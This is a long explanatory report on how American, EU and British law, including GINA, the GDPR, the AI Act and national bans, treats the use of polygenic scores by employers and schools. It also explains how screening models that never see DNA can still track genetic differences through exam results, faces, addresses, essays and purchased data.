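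California's genetic nondiscrimination act, passed in 2011, offers more protection because it extends beyond employment and insurance to other areas, including education. A school that received state money and used scores to choose pupils would be at serious risk of violating it. The act might also prohibit well-meant programs, such as extra reading lessons reserved for children with low scores, because the school would be denying a benefit to other children on the basis of their genes. Chadam's family made no claim under this act, so their case did not test how it applies to schools.

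Other federal laws limit schools only indirectly. Privacy rules for education records restrict whom a school may give a pupil's DNA data to, but they don't stop the school from using the data. If a public school took cheek swabs, that would be a search under the Constitution and would have to be reasonable. A school that obtained scores from parents would avoid that requirement.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids race discrimination by schools that receive federal money. Students can sue over intentional discrimination, but since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, only federal agencies can enforce the Title VI rules against disparate impact. The executive order of April 2025 therefore matters more for schools than for employers. If a school's use of polygenic scores unintentionally kept out most Black applicants, their families would depend on agencies that now have orders not to pursue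 such cases.

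## What European and British law forbids and leaves open

The European Union has no single law like America's GINA. An EU employer that asked applicants for polygenic scores would almost certainly break data protection law, and in several countries a national ban as well. EU rules on equal treatment at work don't mention genes. Britain's position is much the same, except that it has no national ban. European law covers schools as well as employers, and it gives more help than American federal law to people ranked by a model without using their DNA.

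### Equal treatment law

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding in 2009, prohibits discrimination and lists "genetic features" among its examples. But the Charter is addressed to the EU's own institutions, and to national governments when they carry out EU law. Private employers get most of their duties from directives, which each country has to write into its own law:

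- A 2000 directive on race covers racial or ethnic origin, in employment and in education.
- A second directive from 2000 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, in employment and vocational training.
- A 2006 directive covers sex, in employment.

None of these includes genetic features, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has refused to add grounds to them. In 2014 it ruled on the case of Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder who said that his municipality had dismissed him for being obese. The Court held that EU law contains no general ban on obesity discrimination, and that the Charter did not apply because his dismissal fell outside EU law.

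Suppose a private company rejects Tom because of his low education score, in a country with no genetic discrimination law of its own. His best Charter argument comes from *Egenberger*, a 2018 ruling in which the Court let a woman rejected by a Protestant organisation rely on Article 21 directly against it. But an EU directive already covered religious discrimination, so her case fell within EU law. Tom could argue that his does too, because EU data protection law governs the use of his DNA. No court appears to have decided this.

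If Tom has African ancestry, he has a stronger claim. The directives forbid indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. If a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. An artifact in the scores could easily create such a disadvantage, as in the earlier example of a single cut-off. The employer would struggle to show that a score nobody has tested against job performance is appropriate, or that it is necessary when a structured interview predicts better.

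Applicants rarely have the figures to prove such a disadvantage. In 2012 the Court ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin whom a German company had rejected twice without an interview. It held that she had no right to learn whom the company had hired, but that a refusal to give any information could count as evidence against the employer.

The ban on disability discrimination adds little protection, because the Court defines disability as a long-term impairment that hinders someone's working life, and a low polygenic score for education is not such an impairment. In schools, the race directive offers more protection than American federal law. A family whose child lost a place because of an artifact in the scores could sue for indirect discrimination without waiting for a government agency to act.

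### Genetic data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles information about identifiable people, including employers, schools and testing companies. It defines genetic data as personal data about someone's inherited or acquired genetic characteristics that give unique information about their physiology or health and that result "in particular" from analysing a biological sample. Britain's regulator, the ICO, notes that an explanatory passage of the regulation extends this to any analysis that yields equivalent information.

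Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of "special categories" of data, which include genetic data, health data and data on ethnic origin, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Countries may add stricter conditions for genetic data.

A court would probably treat a polygenic score for schooling as genetic data, even if a vendor sends the employer only the final number, because the score describes inherited characteristics and comes from a biological sample. An employer's lawyer might argue that it isn't genetic data because it reveals nothing about physiology or health. That argument won't help an employer that calculates the score itself, because it needs the applicant's DNA file, which can also reveal disease risks. The argument is stronger when the employer receives only the number. In its 2024 report on genomics, the ICO accepts that genomic information used outside medicine may not always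 belong to a special category.

An employer would most likely try the exception for explicit consent. The GDPR requires that consent be freely given, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers this unlikely when an employer asks a current or future employee. An applicant may fear that refusing will count against them. An employer could make consent more credible by proving that refusal carried no penalty, but then applicants with low scores would refuse, and the score would be of little use for ranking applicants.

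The ICO also considers consent unlikely to be appropriate where a school holds power over a family. It notes that children become responsible for their own information as they grow up, so a parent's consent when a child is five may not settle what a school can do with the child's score ten years later.

The other exceptions fit no better. One allows processing that employment law requires or authorises, but no EU law requires employers to collect polygenic scores. Another covers occupational medicine, including assessments of whether an employee is fit to work, but a polygenic score that predicts years of schooling doesn't assess that. A third applies to data that people have plainly made public themselves. If Ines posted her score on an open networking profile, Article 9 would no longer stop a recruiter from reading it, but the recruiter would still need a lawful basis for using it and would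 have to use it fairly.

A relative's polygenic score is the relative's genetic data, and if an employer uses it to judge an applicant, it probably becomes the applicant's genetic data too. The employer would then need an exception under Article 9 for each of them. Regulators can fine organisations that break Article 9 up to €20 million or 4 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation.

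### Whether an inferred score is genetic data

American law probably doesn't cover a polygenic score that a model estimates from an essay. The GDPR might, because the Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly in three rulings on sensitive traits that can be inferred from ordinary data:

- In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption rule that made officials and heads of publicly funded bodies declare their spouse or partner, for publication online. The Court held that a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, so publishing it falls under Article 9.
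- In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that data on visits to certain websites can be sensitive. It does not matter whether the inference is correct, or whether the company was trying to draw it.
- In 2024 it held that a customer's online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even though the medicine may be for somebody else. A probable link is enough.

The table applies this reasoning to the kinds of information a selector might hold.

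| Information about the applicant | Is it genetic data under the GDPR? |
|---|---|
| A DNA file | Yes |
| A polygenic score calculated from that file | Very probably |
| A polygenic score that a model estimates from an essay or photograph | Unsettled, with good arguments on both sides |
| A ranking that happens to track polygenic scores | Probably not |

Suppose a vendor trains a model on people who have both written essays and given DNA, then uses it to estimate applicants' polygenic scores for education from their essays. If the estimates correlate 0.3 with the real scores (an invented figure), they put about 40 percent of people in the wrong half of the score range. On the reasoning in the Meta case, those errors would not take the estimates outside Article 9. The vendor also presents each estimate as a fact about the applicant's DNA, and the words "in particular" in the definition of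 genetic data leave room for data that don't come from a biological sample.

The vendor could answer that the law defines genetic data but not sexual orientation. The definition requires unique information about a person's physiology or health, which a weak guess does not provide, nor is the guess equivalent to what a DNA test would show. In the Lithuanian and pharmacy cases, a reader could draw a fairly strong conclusion about one person from one fact, which nobody can do with a polygenic score and an essay.

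A ranking trained only on ordinary outcomes, such as grades or job ratings, is much further from the definition of genetic data, even if it correlates with applicants' polygenic scores. If any correlation were enough, every exam result would be genetic data, since exam results also correlate with polygenic scores for education. A court is unlikely to put school reports under Article 9 for that reason. The answer might be different if a selector chose a model because it tracked polygenic scores.

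An inference about ethnic origin is more likely to trigger Article 9, which expressly covers data "revealing" it. An employer would be using such data if it sorted applicants into ancestry groups to adjust their polygenic scores, or if it used a model to infer their ethnic origins from names or photographs.

An organisation must also use ordinary personal data fairly, collect no more than it needs and tell people what it does with their data. A rejected applicant can demand a copy of the data held about them, including any scores a model produced.

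In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes had not become law by December 2026. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states rejected this in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, a report for the privacy profession's association, the member states' position would allow some use of sensitive data in training AI models, with safeguards. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

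### Decisions made by a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A fully automated decision that uses genetic data requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

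Article 22 may still apply when a recruiter looks at the ranking before sending the rejections. In 2023 the Court ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold banks scores estimating how likely customers were to repay loans. It held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor selling a polygenic or other hiring score would be making an automated decision if employers nearly always followed the score.

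Applicants can also ask how a decision came about. In a 2025 case about an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the Court held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how their own data were used. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, so neither a list of a million variant weights nor the settings of a stacked model would satisfy the rule.

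The Commission's November 2025 proposal would also rewrite Article 22. A Council draft that leaked in early 2026 appears to have dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the original article applies.

### The AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of artificial intelligence and imposes heavy duties on others it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or help decide on promotion and dismissal. In education, it includes systems that decide admissions at any level or assess what level of education someone should receive. Systems that do only minor preparatory work can be exempt, but not if they profile people, which includes ranking applicants by predicted performance.

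These categories depend on what a system is for, so a model that uses essays is high-risk whether or not it also uses a polygenic score. It is less clear whether a plain polygenic score with a cut-off is covered, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some basic statistical tools from the definition of an AI system, and a fixed weighted sum might be one of them. The GDPR would still apply to the score.

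None of the act's bans names genetic data, but a few come close to covering it. One forbids systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. It would cover a tool that guessed applicants' race from photographs in order to adjust their scores, but not one that guessed their education scores from the same photographs, because ability and genetic traits are not on that list. It is unclear whether DNA itself counts as biometric data here. Another ban covers "social scoring", which includes rating people over time on predicted personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting. This ban probably would not cover using an education score to choose students, because the setting is related, but it might cover using a school's score to refuse someone a flat.

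Companies that develop high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination based on genetic features, so this duty can reasonably be read to include bias against people with certain genetic traits. No regulator seems to have required such a check. The data will also have to be representative enough of the people the system will judge. If a polygenic score is an input, the GWAS behind it should arguably meet this standard too, and a GWAS of Europeans would fail it for applicants of varied ancestry.

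The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. This regulation is separate from the unfinished GDPR package.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans on race inference from biometric data and on social scoring | In force since February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk hiring and education systems | December 2, 2027 |
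| Latest date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The Commission had wanted the duties to start only once technical standards were ready. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas.

A system already on the market before December 2, 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could therefore launch a hiring model in 2027 and keep selling the same version to private employers without examining its training data. How much retraining would count as a significant change is unsettled, which matters for models that vendors update often. As of December 2026, a rejected applicant in the EU therefore has to rely mainly on the GDPR and equal treatment law.

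One part of the 2026 regulation matters to anyone who wants to check a model for genetic proxies, since an auditor can't do that without genetic data. A new Article 4a allows companies to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. It covers both the developers of AI systems and the organisations that use them, high-risk or not. The conditions are strict:

1. The use must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job.
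2. The company must limit reuse of the data, pseudonymise them and control who has access.
3. No other party may receive or see them.
4. The company must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
5. Its records must explain why nothing else would have worked.

An employer could hardly use Article 4a to justify taking saliva from applicants. A research cohort with genotypes and school records might answer the same question, so the samples would not be strictly necessary. The ban on sharing also seems to prevent an employer from sending DNA files to an outside auditor. It would be more practical to run the model on the cohort's data, under the research rules that already govern them. Article 4a does not require organisations that only use a model, or that develop one outside the high-risk list, to look for bias.

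### National bans and the Oviedo Convention

Several European countries ban genetic testing by employers outright. In *Genetic discrimination in workplace, insurance industry and legal system*, Grassi, Costantino and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on genetic discrimination laws, prioritizing the G7 countries, and found that legal approaches vary widely. The wording of these laws matters a great deal, as four national examples show.

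| Country | Main law | What an employer may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Genetic Diagnostics Act (2009) | Demand a genetic test, or demand, accept or use the results of an earlier one |
| Austria | Gene Technology Act (1994) | Collect, demand, accept or use results of genetic analyses, or ask for a sample to analyse |
| France | Civil Code and Labour Code | Discriminate, directly or indirectly, because of genetic characteristics |
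| Portugal | Law 12/2005 | Demand a genetic test or earlier results, even if the worker consents |

German and Austrian law is stricter than GINA when applicants volunteer a score, because the employer may not even accept the results. Portuguese law bars employers from demanding genetic information even with the person's consent, with a narrow exception for protecting workers' health and safety.

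The German act also forbids an employer to disadvantage someone because of a relative's genetic characteristics or because the person refused a test. Before the act, the state of Hesse denied a young teacher a permanent civil service post because her father had Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness that she had a 50 percent chance of developing. She had not taken the test for it. A court in Darmstadt ruled in her favor in 2004.

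In Austria an employer would have only a weak argument that an education score is outside the law. The act defines genetic analysis by what it can show about disease, disease risk or carrier status, but the DNA data needed to calculate the score can also show disease risks.

France is the most restrictive of the four. Its Civil Code allows examination of a person's genetic characteristics only for medicine, scientific research or identification, so a consumer test of talents or personality is itself illegal there. The code also bans discrimination based on genetic characteristics, in terms broad enough to cover schools. Refusing to hire someone for that reason is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine.

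The French Labour Code is also the most useful of the four against models that use no DNA, because its list of grounds for indirect discrimination includes genetic characteristics. GINA excludes indirect discrimination claims. A French applicant could argue that an essay-based model puts people with certain genetic variants at a particular disadvantage. She would need evidence that the model's output correlates strongly enough with polygenic scores to matter, and the employer could still defend the model as a necessary and appropriate way to predict performance. Nobody appears to have brought such a case.

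The Oviedo Convention of 1997 is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Article 11 prohibits any discrimination against a person because of their genetic heritage. Article 12 allows tests that predict genetic disease only for health purposes or health research, which rules out using them to screen job applicants. A polygenic score for schooling doesn't predict disease, so Article 12 would not obviously cover it, but Article 11 would.

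About 30 countries have ratified the convention, including France and Portugal. Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom have not signed it. The convention has no court to which an individual can complain, so its effect on a rejected applicant depends on whether and how their country has put it into law.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects people from discrimination on nine grounds: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Genetic traits are not among them. An employer that rejected Tom only because of his education score would not break the act unless the score disadvantaged his racial group without justification. A person with a genetic predisposition to a disease generally does not count as disabled under the act before symptoms appear.

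A few other laws limit employers and schools in Britain. The Equality Act restricts health questions before a job offer, which would cover a request for a polygenic score for depression but probably not one for schooling. The Human Tissue Act 2004 makes it a crime to hold someone's hair, saliva or other bodily material in order to analyse their DNA without consent. An employer would commit an offence by secretly testing the saliva on an applicant's coffee cup, but not by testing an applicant who had signed a consent form. State schools must also respect the European Convention on Human Rights, whose ban on discrimination has an open-ended list of grounds that could include genetic traits.

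Most of the protection therefore comes from data protection law. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including the definition of genetic data and the Article 9 ban. In *What if we use genetic testing?*, the regulator, the ICO, advises employers not to use genetic tests to predict a worker's future health and not to insist on seeing earlier results. It accepts testing only as a last resort, where a detectable condition could endanger others or a workplace carries a particular risk for people with certain variants, and the test must be scientifically valid for that purpose. The guidance is about health and doesn't discuss scores for schooling or personality, but no such score could meet the last-resort requirement.

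The ICO's genomics report deals with non-medical scores more directly. It warns that organisations could come to see traits that the law does not protect as undesirable, and could treat a probability as a certainty. It suggests that the GDPR's fairness principle and its rules on sensitive data and automated decisions could reduce the harm. But the report says that genomic information outside medicine may not count as sensitive data, which would remove much of that protection. The legal status of inferences about a person's traits is the least clear.

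The ICO also describes a hypothetical scheme in which a company calculates scores for ADHD and dyslexia to help schools allocate support, then sells parents extra scores for educational attainment, sport and music. It notes that the company would be using the data for a new purpose, and that the scores could end up in a permanent record. A child with a favorable score who lives in difficult circumstances might be overlooked. The ICO does not say whether the scheme would be lawful.

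British law on inferred data is also less certain than EU law. Since April 2024, the ICO's *What is special category data?* has no longer treated the certainty of an inference as a factor in deciding whether it is sensitive. That is close to the Court of Justice's view that a probable link is enough. The Court ruled on inference after Britain left the EU, though, so British judges may consider those rulings but need not follow them.

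The question has mattered more in Britain since the country relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in effect since February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The remaining restriction applies only to significant decisions based entirely or partly on special category data. The employment law firm Littler expects the new rules to make automated decisions much easier for British employers than for those in the EU.

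A British employer can now let a model reject applicants based on their essays, but it must tell them about the decision, let them contest it and provide a human review if they ask. If the model also uses a polygenic score, a stricter rule applies, and the employer needs explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest. The law has not settled whether a score estimated from the essay is genetic data, so it is unclear whether the stricter rule covers a model that makes such estimates. An employer that wanted to avoid that rule would have a reason not to find out what its model had learned about applicants' genes.

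## How genetic differences enter a model that never sees DNA

A screening model that receives only essays, photographs, exam results or addresses can still rank applicants partly along genetic lines. Genetic differences can reach it in four ways:

- Some records describe the health of an applicant's relatives.
- DNA influences some of the features that models use, such as test results, faces and voices.
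- Other features share a cause with polygenic scores, such as the region, family or ancestry group a person comes from.
- A vendor may buy in data without knowing that part of it came from a genetic test.

### Records of relatives' health

A relative's illness is most informative about an applicant's genes when a single gene causes it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) use the example of Huntington's disease in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. Someone whose parent had the disease, like the teacher whom the state of Hesse refused a permanent post, has a 50 percent chance of developing it. If a grandparent had it and nobody knows whether the parent inherited the gene, the chance is 25 percent. One answer about a parent on a medical questionnaire can therefore raise an applicant's estimated risk from remote to 50 percent.

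A model may still get the same information without the questionnaire. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that it could use visits to the website of a Huntington's support group. A résumé could reveal as much, for example if an applicant lists years of volunteering for a Huntington's charity. These examples are hypothetical, and the disease is so rare that data on a few thousand past employees would probably include no cases for a model to learn from. A large language model could make the connection without such cases, because its training text already describes the disease as inherited.

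Relatives' health is much less informative about schooling or ability, which depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects.

### Test results, faces and voices

Genetic information most commonly enters a model without DNA data through exam results. In the Bristol study, pupils' polygenic scores for education correlated 0.37 with their exam results at 16, so a model that uses exam results also gets some of the information in those scores.

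Genetic differences can also enter a model, more surprisingly, through photographs of faces. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm that estimates personality from one photograph. Its developers, Kachur and colleagues, first trained it on photographs and questionnaire answers from 12,447 volunteers, and later expanded the sample to about 128,000 people. The questionnaire measured the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The algorithm's estimates had correlations of 0.14 to 0.36 with people's own answers, so they explained 2 to 13 percent of the variance in those answers.

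Guenzel and colleagues ran the algorithm on the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 graduates of American MBA programs and compared the results with their careers. They ranked the graduates by how favorable their estimated traits were for pay. In the first job after the degree, men in the top fifth earned 8.4 percent more than men in the bottom fifth, and the gap for women was 11.8 percent. Controlling for race, attractiveness, age, business school and features of the photograph, such as blur and smiling, reduced the gaps to 4.3 percent for men and 4.7 percent for women. A data company estimated the pay figures from details such as job title, employer and location.

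The estimated traits were only weakly related to grades or test scores, so an employer could learn something from them that a transcript doesn't show. Companies have already sold this kind of assessment. According to Guenzel and colleagues, the video interview company HireVue said its algorithms gave "excellent insight" into interpersonal skills and personality.

The study gives three possible reasons why a face might reveal personality. The same DNA may influence both face and personality, hormones before and after birth may affect both, and people may develop certain traits because of how others react to their looks. The study measured no DNA, so it can't show how much each one contributes.

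Guenzel and colleagues cite estimates that genes account for 30 to 60 percent of the differences in Big Five traits, so a person's full genetic predisposition would correlate 0.55 to 0.77 with the trait. By a rough calculation, if personality were the only connection between the photograph and those genes, the algorithm's output would correlate 0.08 to 0.28 with the predisposition. Its correlation with a polygenic score would be lower still, because scores capture only part of the predisposition.

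Photographs reveal much more about ancestry. The researchers' classifications of graduates' race, gender and age from names and photographs had correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 with business schools' records.

Voices probably carry genetic information too, since they depend partly on anatomy. Guenzel and colleagues mention a study by Gow and others that estimated managers' personalities from their speech in conference calls, but that is evidence about personality, not DNA.

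### Why choosing able people raises the average score

A model that measures ability well will favor people with high polygenic scores even if it has no genetic input. The figures from Wolfram's study of children born in 1958 show by how much. The essay model's predictions correlated 0.75 with the children's general ability, and the 33 polygenic scores combined correlated 0.39 with it. Suppose that ability is the only connection between the essays and the combined score:

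1. The correlation between the model's output and the polygenic score is then 0.75 × 0.39 = 0.29.
2. The tenth of children with the highest output average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean output.
3. Their average polygenic score is therefore 0.29 × 1.75 = 0.51 standard deviations above the mean.

| Basis for choosing the top tenth | Correlation with polygenic score | Average polygenic score of those chosen (standard deviations) |
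|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 0 |
| Essay model | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Perfect measure of ability | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Polygenic score itself | 1 | 1.75 |

About 21 percent of the children the essay model picked would be in the top tenth for the polygenic score, compared with 10 percent of children picked by lottery. About 30 percent of the model's picks would have a below-average score.

Any selection on ability shifts the average polygenic score of those selected, and selecting on a better measure of ability shifts it more. If an auditor found that a firm's recruits averaged half a standard deviation above other applicants on a polygenic score for education, that alone would not show that the firm's model had learned anything genetic. The firm might just have hired people who did well in exams.

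The figure of 0.29 depends on the assumption that ability is the only connection between the essay model's output and the polygenic scores. The two correlations alone allow any value between −0.32 and 0.90, and the main text of Wolfram's article doesn't report the actual value. But adding the scores to the essays improved the prediction of ability only minimally, which narrows the range. If the model's output and the scores were unrelated, combining them would have raised the variance explained from 57 to 72 percent. With a correlation of 0.29 it would have risen to 60 percent, and with a correlation of about 0.5 it would not have risen at all. The true value is therefore probably around 0.3 or somewhat higher.

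Even a higher correlation would not prove that the essays carried genetic information unrelated to ability. The tests in the 1958 study measured ability imperfectly, which weakens both correlations in the calculation. If two sittings of the same test would correlate 0.8 (an invented figure), the essays and the score would correlate 0.29 / 0.8 = 0.37 through true ability alone.

### Region, family background and ancestry

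A feature such as an address can track polygenic scores even if the applicant's DNA had no influence on it. In a 2019 study, Abdellaoui and colleagues compared the average polygenic scores of different regions of Great Britain for many traits. After they minimized differences in ancestry, scores for education varied more between regions than scores for any other trait, with lower averages in poor coal-mining areas. Migration had widened the gaps during the twentieth century, because people with higher scores tended to move to richer places.

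Regional averages of the education score also reflect living conditions. Among individuals, a polygenic score for height explained 21 percent of the differences in height, and the education score explained 1 percent. Across regions, the average education score explained 64 percent of the differences in average height, more than the height score's 52 percent. This is probably because children in richer regions grow taller and people there have higher education scores on average.

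Abdellaoui, Dolan and colleagues (2022), in *Gene–environment correlations across geographic regions affect genome-wide association studies*, examined the same problem with data on up to 43,516 British siblings. Across individuals, the education score had a coefficient of 0.12 for household income. Between siblings it fell to 0.06, and it fell to 0.04 when the researchers also included the neighborhood's average score, which had a coefficient of 0.31. In a larger sample, a person's current neighborhood explained about 14 percent of the differences in household income, and their place of birth explained about 5 percent.

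A model that uses addresses therefore learns a good deal about income but probably much less about any one person's DNA. In *Geographic Clustering of Polygenic Scores at Different Stages of the Life Course*, Domingue, Rehkopf and colleagues (2018) found that differences between American states accounted for 2 to 4 percent of the variation in scores for height and smoking, and for relatively little in the other scores. Two percent corresponds to a correlation of only 0.14. British neighborhoods are much smaller than American states and may separate people more sharply.

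The usual correction for ancestry doesn't remove the geographic pattern in education scores. *Apparent latent structure within the UK Biobank sample* reports that the scores were still associated with birthplace after adjustment for 40 principal components and the center where people were examined, and that the north–south pattern hardly changed.

A person's own DNA can also influence where they live. *Genetic effects on migration behavior contribute to increasing spatial differentiation*, a study of more than 180,000 Estonians, found that people with higher polygenic scores for education moved disproportionately to the country's two largest cities. Comparisons between siblings suggested that direct genetic effects explained part of this migration. An applicant's current address may therefore reveal more about their genes than their birthplace, which they didn't choose.

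Family background can also show in an essay. Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, analyzed about 240,000 essays by 60,000 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. They used software to sort the content into 70 topics and count features of style, such as commas and long words. They tested how well these measures predicted applicants' reported family income and their scores on the SAT, the standard American admissions test.

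| Predictor | Variance in household income explained | Variance in SAT score explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 12% | |
| Essay style | 13% | 44% |
| Essay topics | 16% | 49% |
| Topics and style together | 17% | 53% |

Essays were more closely related to family income than SAT scores were. Applicants who wrote more about managing their time tended to have lower SAT scores and poorer families, while those who wrote more about seeking answers to big questions tended to have higher scores and richer families. Essay topics still explained 25 to 40 percent of the variance in SAT scores among applicants with similar family incomes.

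The study had no DNA data, but the report's earlier figures allow a rough estimate of how closely such essays might follow an education score. The essay topics correlated 0.70 with SAT scores, and the education score correlated 0.37 with exam results in Bristol, which gives 0.70 × 0.37 = 0.26 through academic achievement. The topics correlated 0.40 with family income, and the education score correlated 0.21 with adults' household income in Kweon and colleagues' British sample, which gives 0.40 × 0.21 = 0.08 through income. The income estimate is probably too high, since an applicant shares only half of each parent's DNA. The two estimates overlap, so they can't simply be added. They suggest that an essay model would follow education scores mainly because essays reflect achievement.

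Applicants wrote these essays before chatbots could help them. In a later study, Alvero and others compared more than 150,000 application essays with over 25,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated from the same prompts. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns*, the AI essays resembled those of privileged men. If most applicants now use such tools, essays may reveal less about applicants' families than they did in 2016.

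In Wolfram's data, the first ten principal components of ancestry predicted neither ability nor education, which is unsurprising because the people sampled had such similar ancestry. In a mixed pool of applicants, a model could infer ancestry from names, photographs or schools, and its output might then correlate with polygenic scores simply because average scores differ between groups. Those differences can be artifacts of how an analyst built the score, so a correlation across the whole pool could reveal more about the score than about the model.

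### Data bought from outside

Vendors can add information that applicants never supplied. Prince and Schwarcz describe firms that collect data on purchases, search queries, social media activity and location from outside sources. When these data reach a screening model, a column may have a vague label such as "health interest", and the buyer may have no record of how it was produced.

Genetic data already move between organizations in ways that customers may not expect. Ramanan, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis*, give several examples:

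- In 2024 the company Tempus AI bought Ambry Genetics, which sequences DNA for about 400,000 patients a year, and said it would use the data to extend its own products.
- In 2023 hackers used recycled passwords to enter about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe. Through a feature that connects relatives, they reached information on about 5.5 million more people. They obtained ancestry information and relatives' names, not DNA.
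- In the same year, the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company behind the testing service Vitagene $75,000. It accused the firm of leaving genetic data unsecured and changing its privacy policy retroactively without proper notice or consent.

None of these cases involved a hiring or admissions vendor. They show that genetic data can move between organizations, but not that it has reached a screening model. Still, purchased data could contain far more genetic information than an essay or a photograph. If a purchased column were a polygenic score under another name, selecting the top tenth of applicants on it would raise the average polygenic score of those selected by the full 1.75 standard deviations. A buyer can rule this out only if the vendor documents where each column came from.

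### What researchers have tested

None of the studies described here compared the output of a hiring or admissions model in use with applicants' DNA, so none shows that such a model contains genetic proxies. The studies of California essays and MBA photographs had no genetic data, and those of British, American and Estonian geography had genetic data but no screening model.

Wolfram's study comes closest to testing whether a model that never sees DNA picks up genetic differences, because the same people had written essays and given DNA. But it used a research model of eleven-year-olds' essays, and the correlation of about 0.3 between the model's output and the polygenic scores is an inference.

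The other correlations calculated here are weaker inferences because they come from multiplying results from different groups of people, such as University of California applicants and Bristol schoolchildren. The applicants had also already passed through some selection, which would tend to lower a correlation. The estimates include only the connection used in the calculation, so the true values could be higher.

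### When a proxy is objectionable

If every measure of ability is related to polygenic scores, a correlation with those scores can't be enough to make a model unfair. Under Prince and Schwarcz's narrower test, a neutral practice is proxy discrimination only if it harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of that harm. The firm doesn't have to intend this or know about it.

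Prince and Schwarcz illustrate the test for proxy discrimination with an imaginary life insurer. Its model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers. If the insurer added applicants' genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop being predictive, so it is a proxy for genetic information. If the insurer added race instead, membership would predict claims just as well as before. Prince and Schwarcz therefore would not call the practice proxy discrimination by race, although it may harm African Americans more than others.

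The same test applies to Wolfram's essay model. If ability is the only connection between essays and DNA, adding the polygenic scores would lower the essay model's coefficient only from 0.75 to 0.70. But polygenic scores capture only part of the genetic differences between people. Abdellaoui and colleagues give a heritability of about 43 percent for childhood intelligence, based on twin studies. If an analyst could add that whole genetic contribution, the coefficient would fall to 0.56, three quarters of its original value, so the essays are mostly not a stand-in for genes. The coefficient will fall somewhat whenever genes influence the ability that an essay displays, which makes the test harder to interpret for ability than for the Facebook group.

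Prince and Schwarcz argue that when the law bans a trait, a model will inevitably find proxies for it if no permitted data can supply the trait's predictive power more directly. This argument is theoretical, and its force depends on what the model predicts. In the Bristol study, the education score added almost no predictive power to earlier exam results, so reconstructing it would do little to improve a model that already has good school records. The risk is greater for a model that predicts long sick leave or the cost of health insurance, because a work history contains little of the information in a genetic test. It is also greater when a school selects very young children, who have no earlier results.

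Using a proxy for genetic information can be wrong even if the proxy is accurate. Laws such as the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act are meant to protect people from outcomes such as losing a job because of a worrying test result. A model that produces the same outcome from browsing data defeats that purpose, whatever the firm intended.

The contrary view is that an employer may choose people for a relevant quality without asking where the quality comes from. A music school that auditions violinists is not discriminating genetically just because some musical talent is inherited. American age discrimination law draws a similar line. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a case about a worker dismissed shortly before he qualified for a pension, the Supreme Court held that years of service are distinct from age, although the two are correlated. The ruling would have been different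 if the employer had used pension status to pick out older workers.

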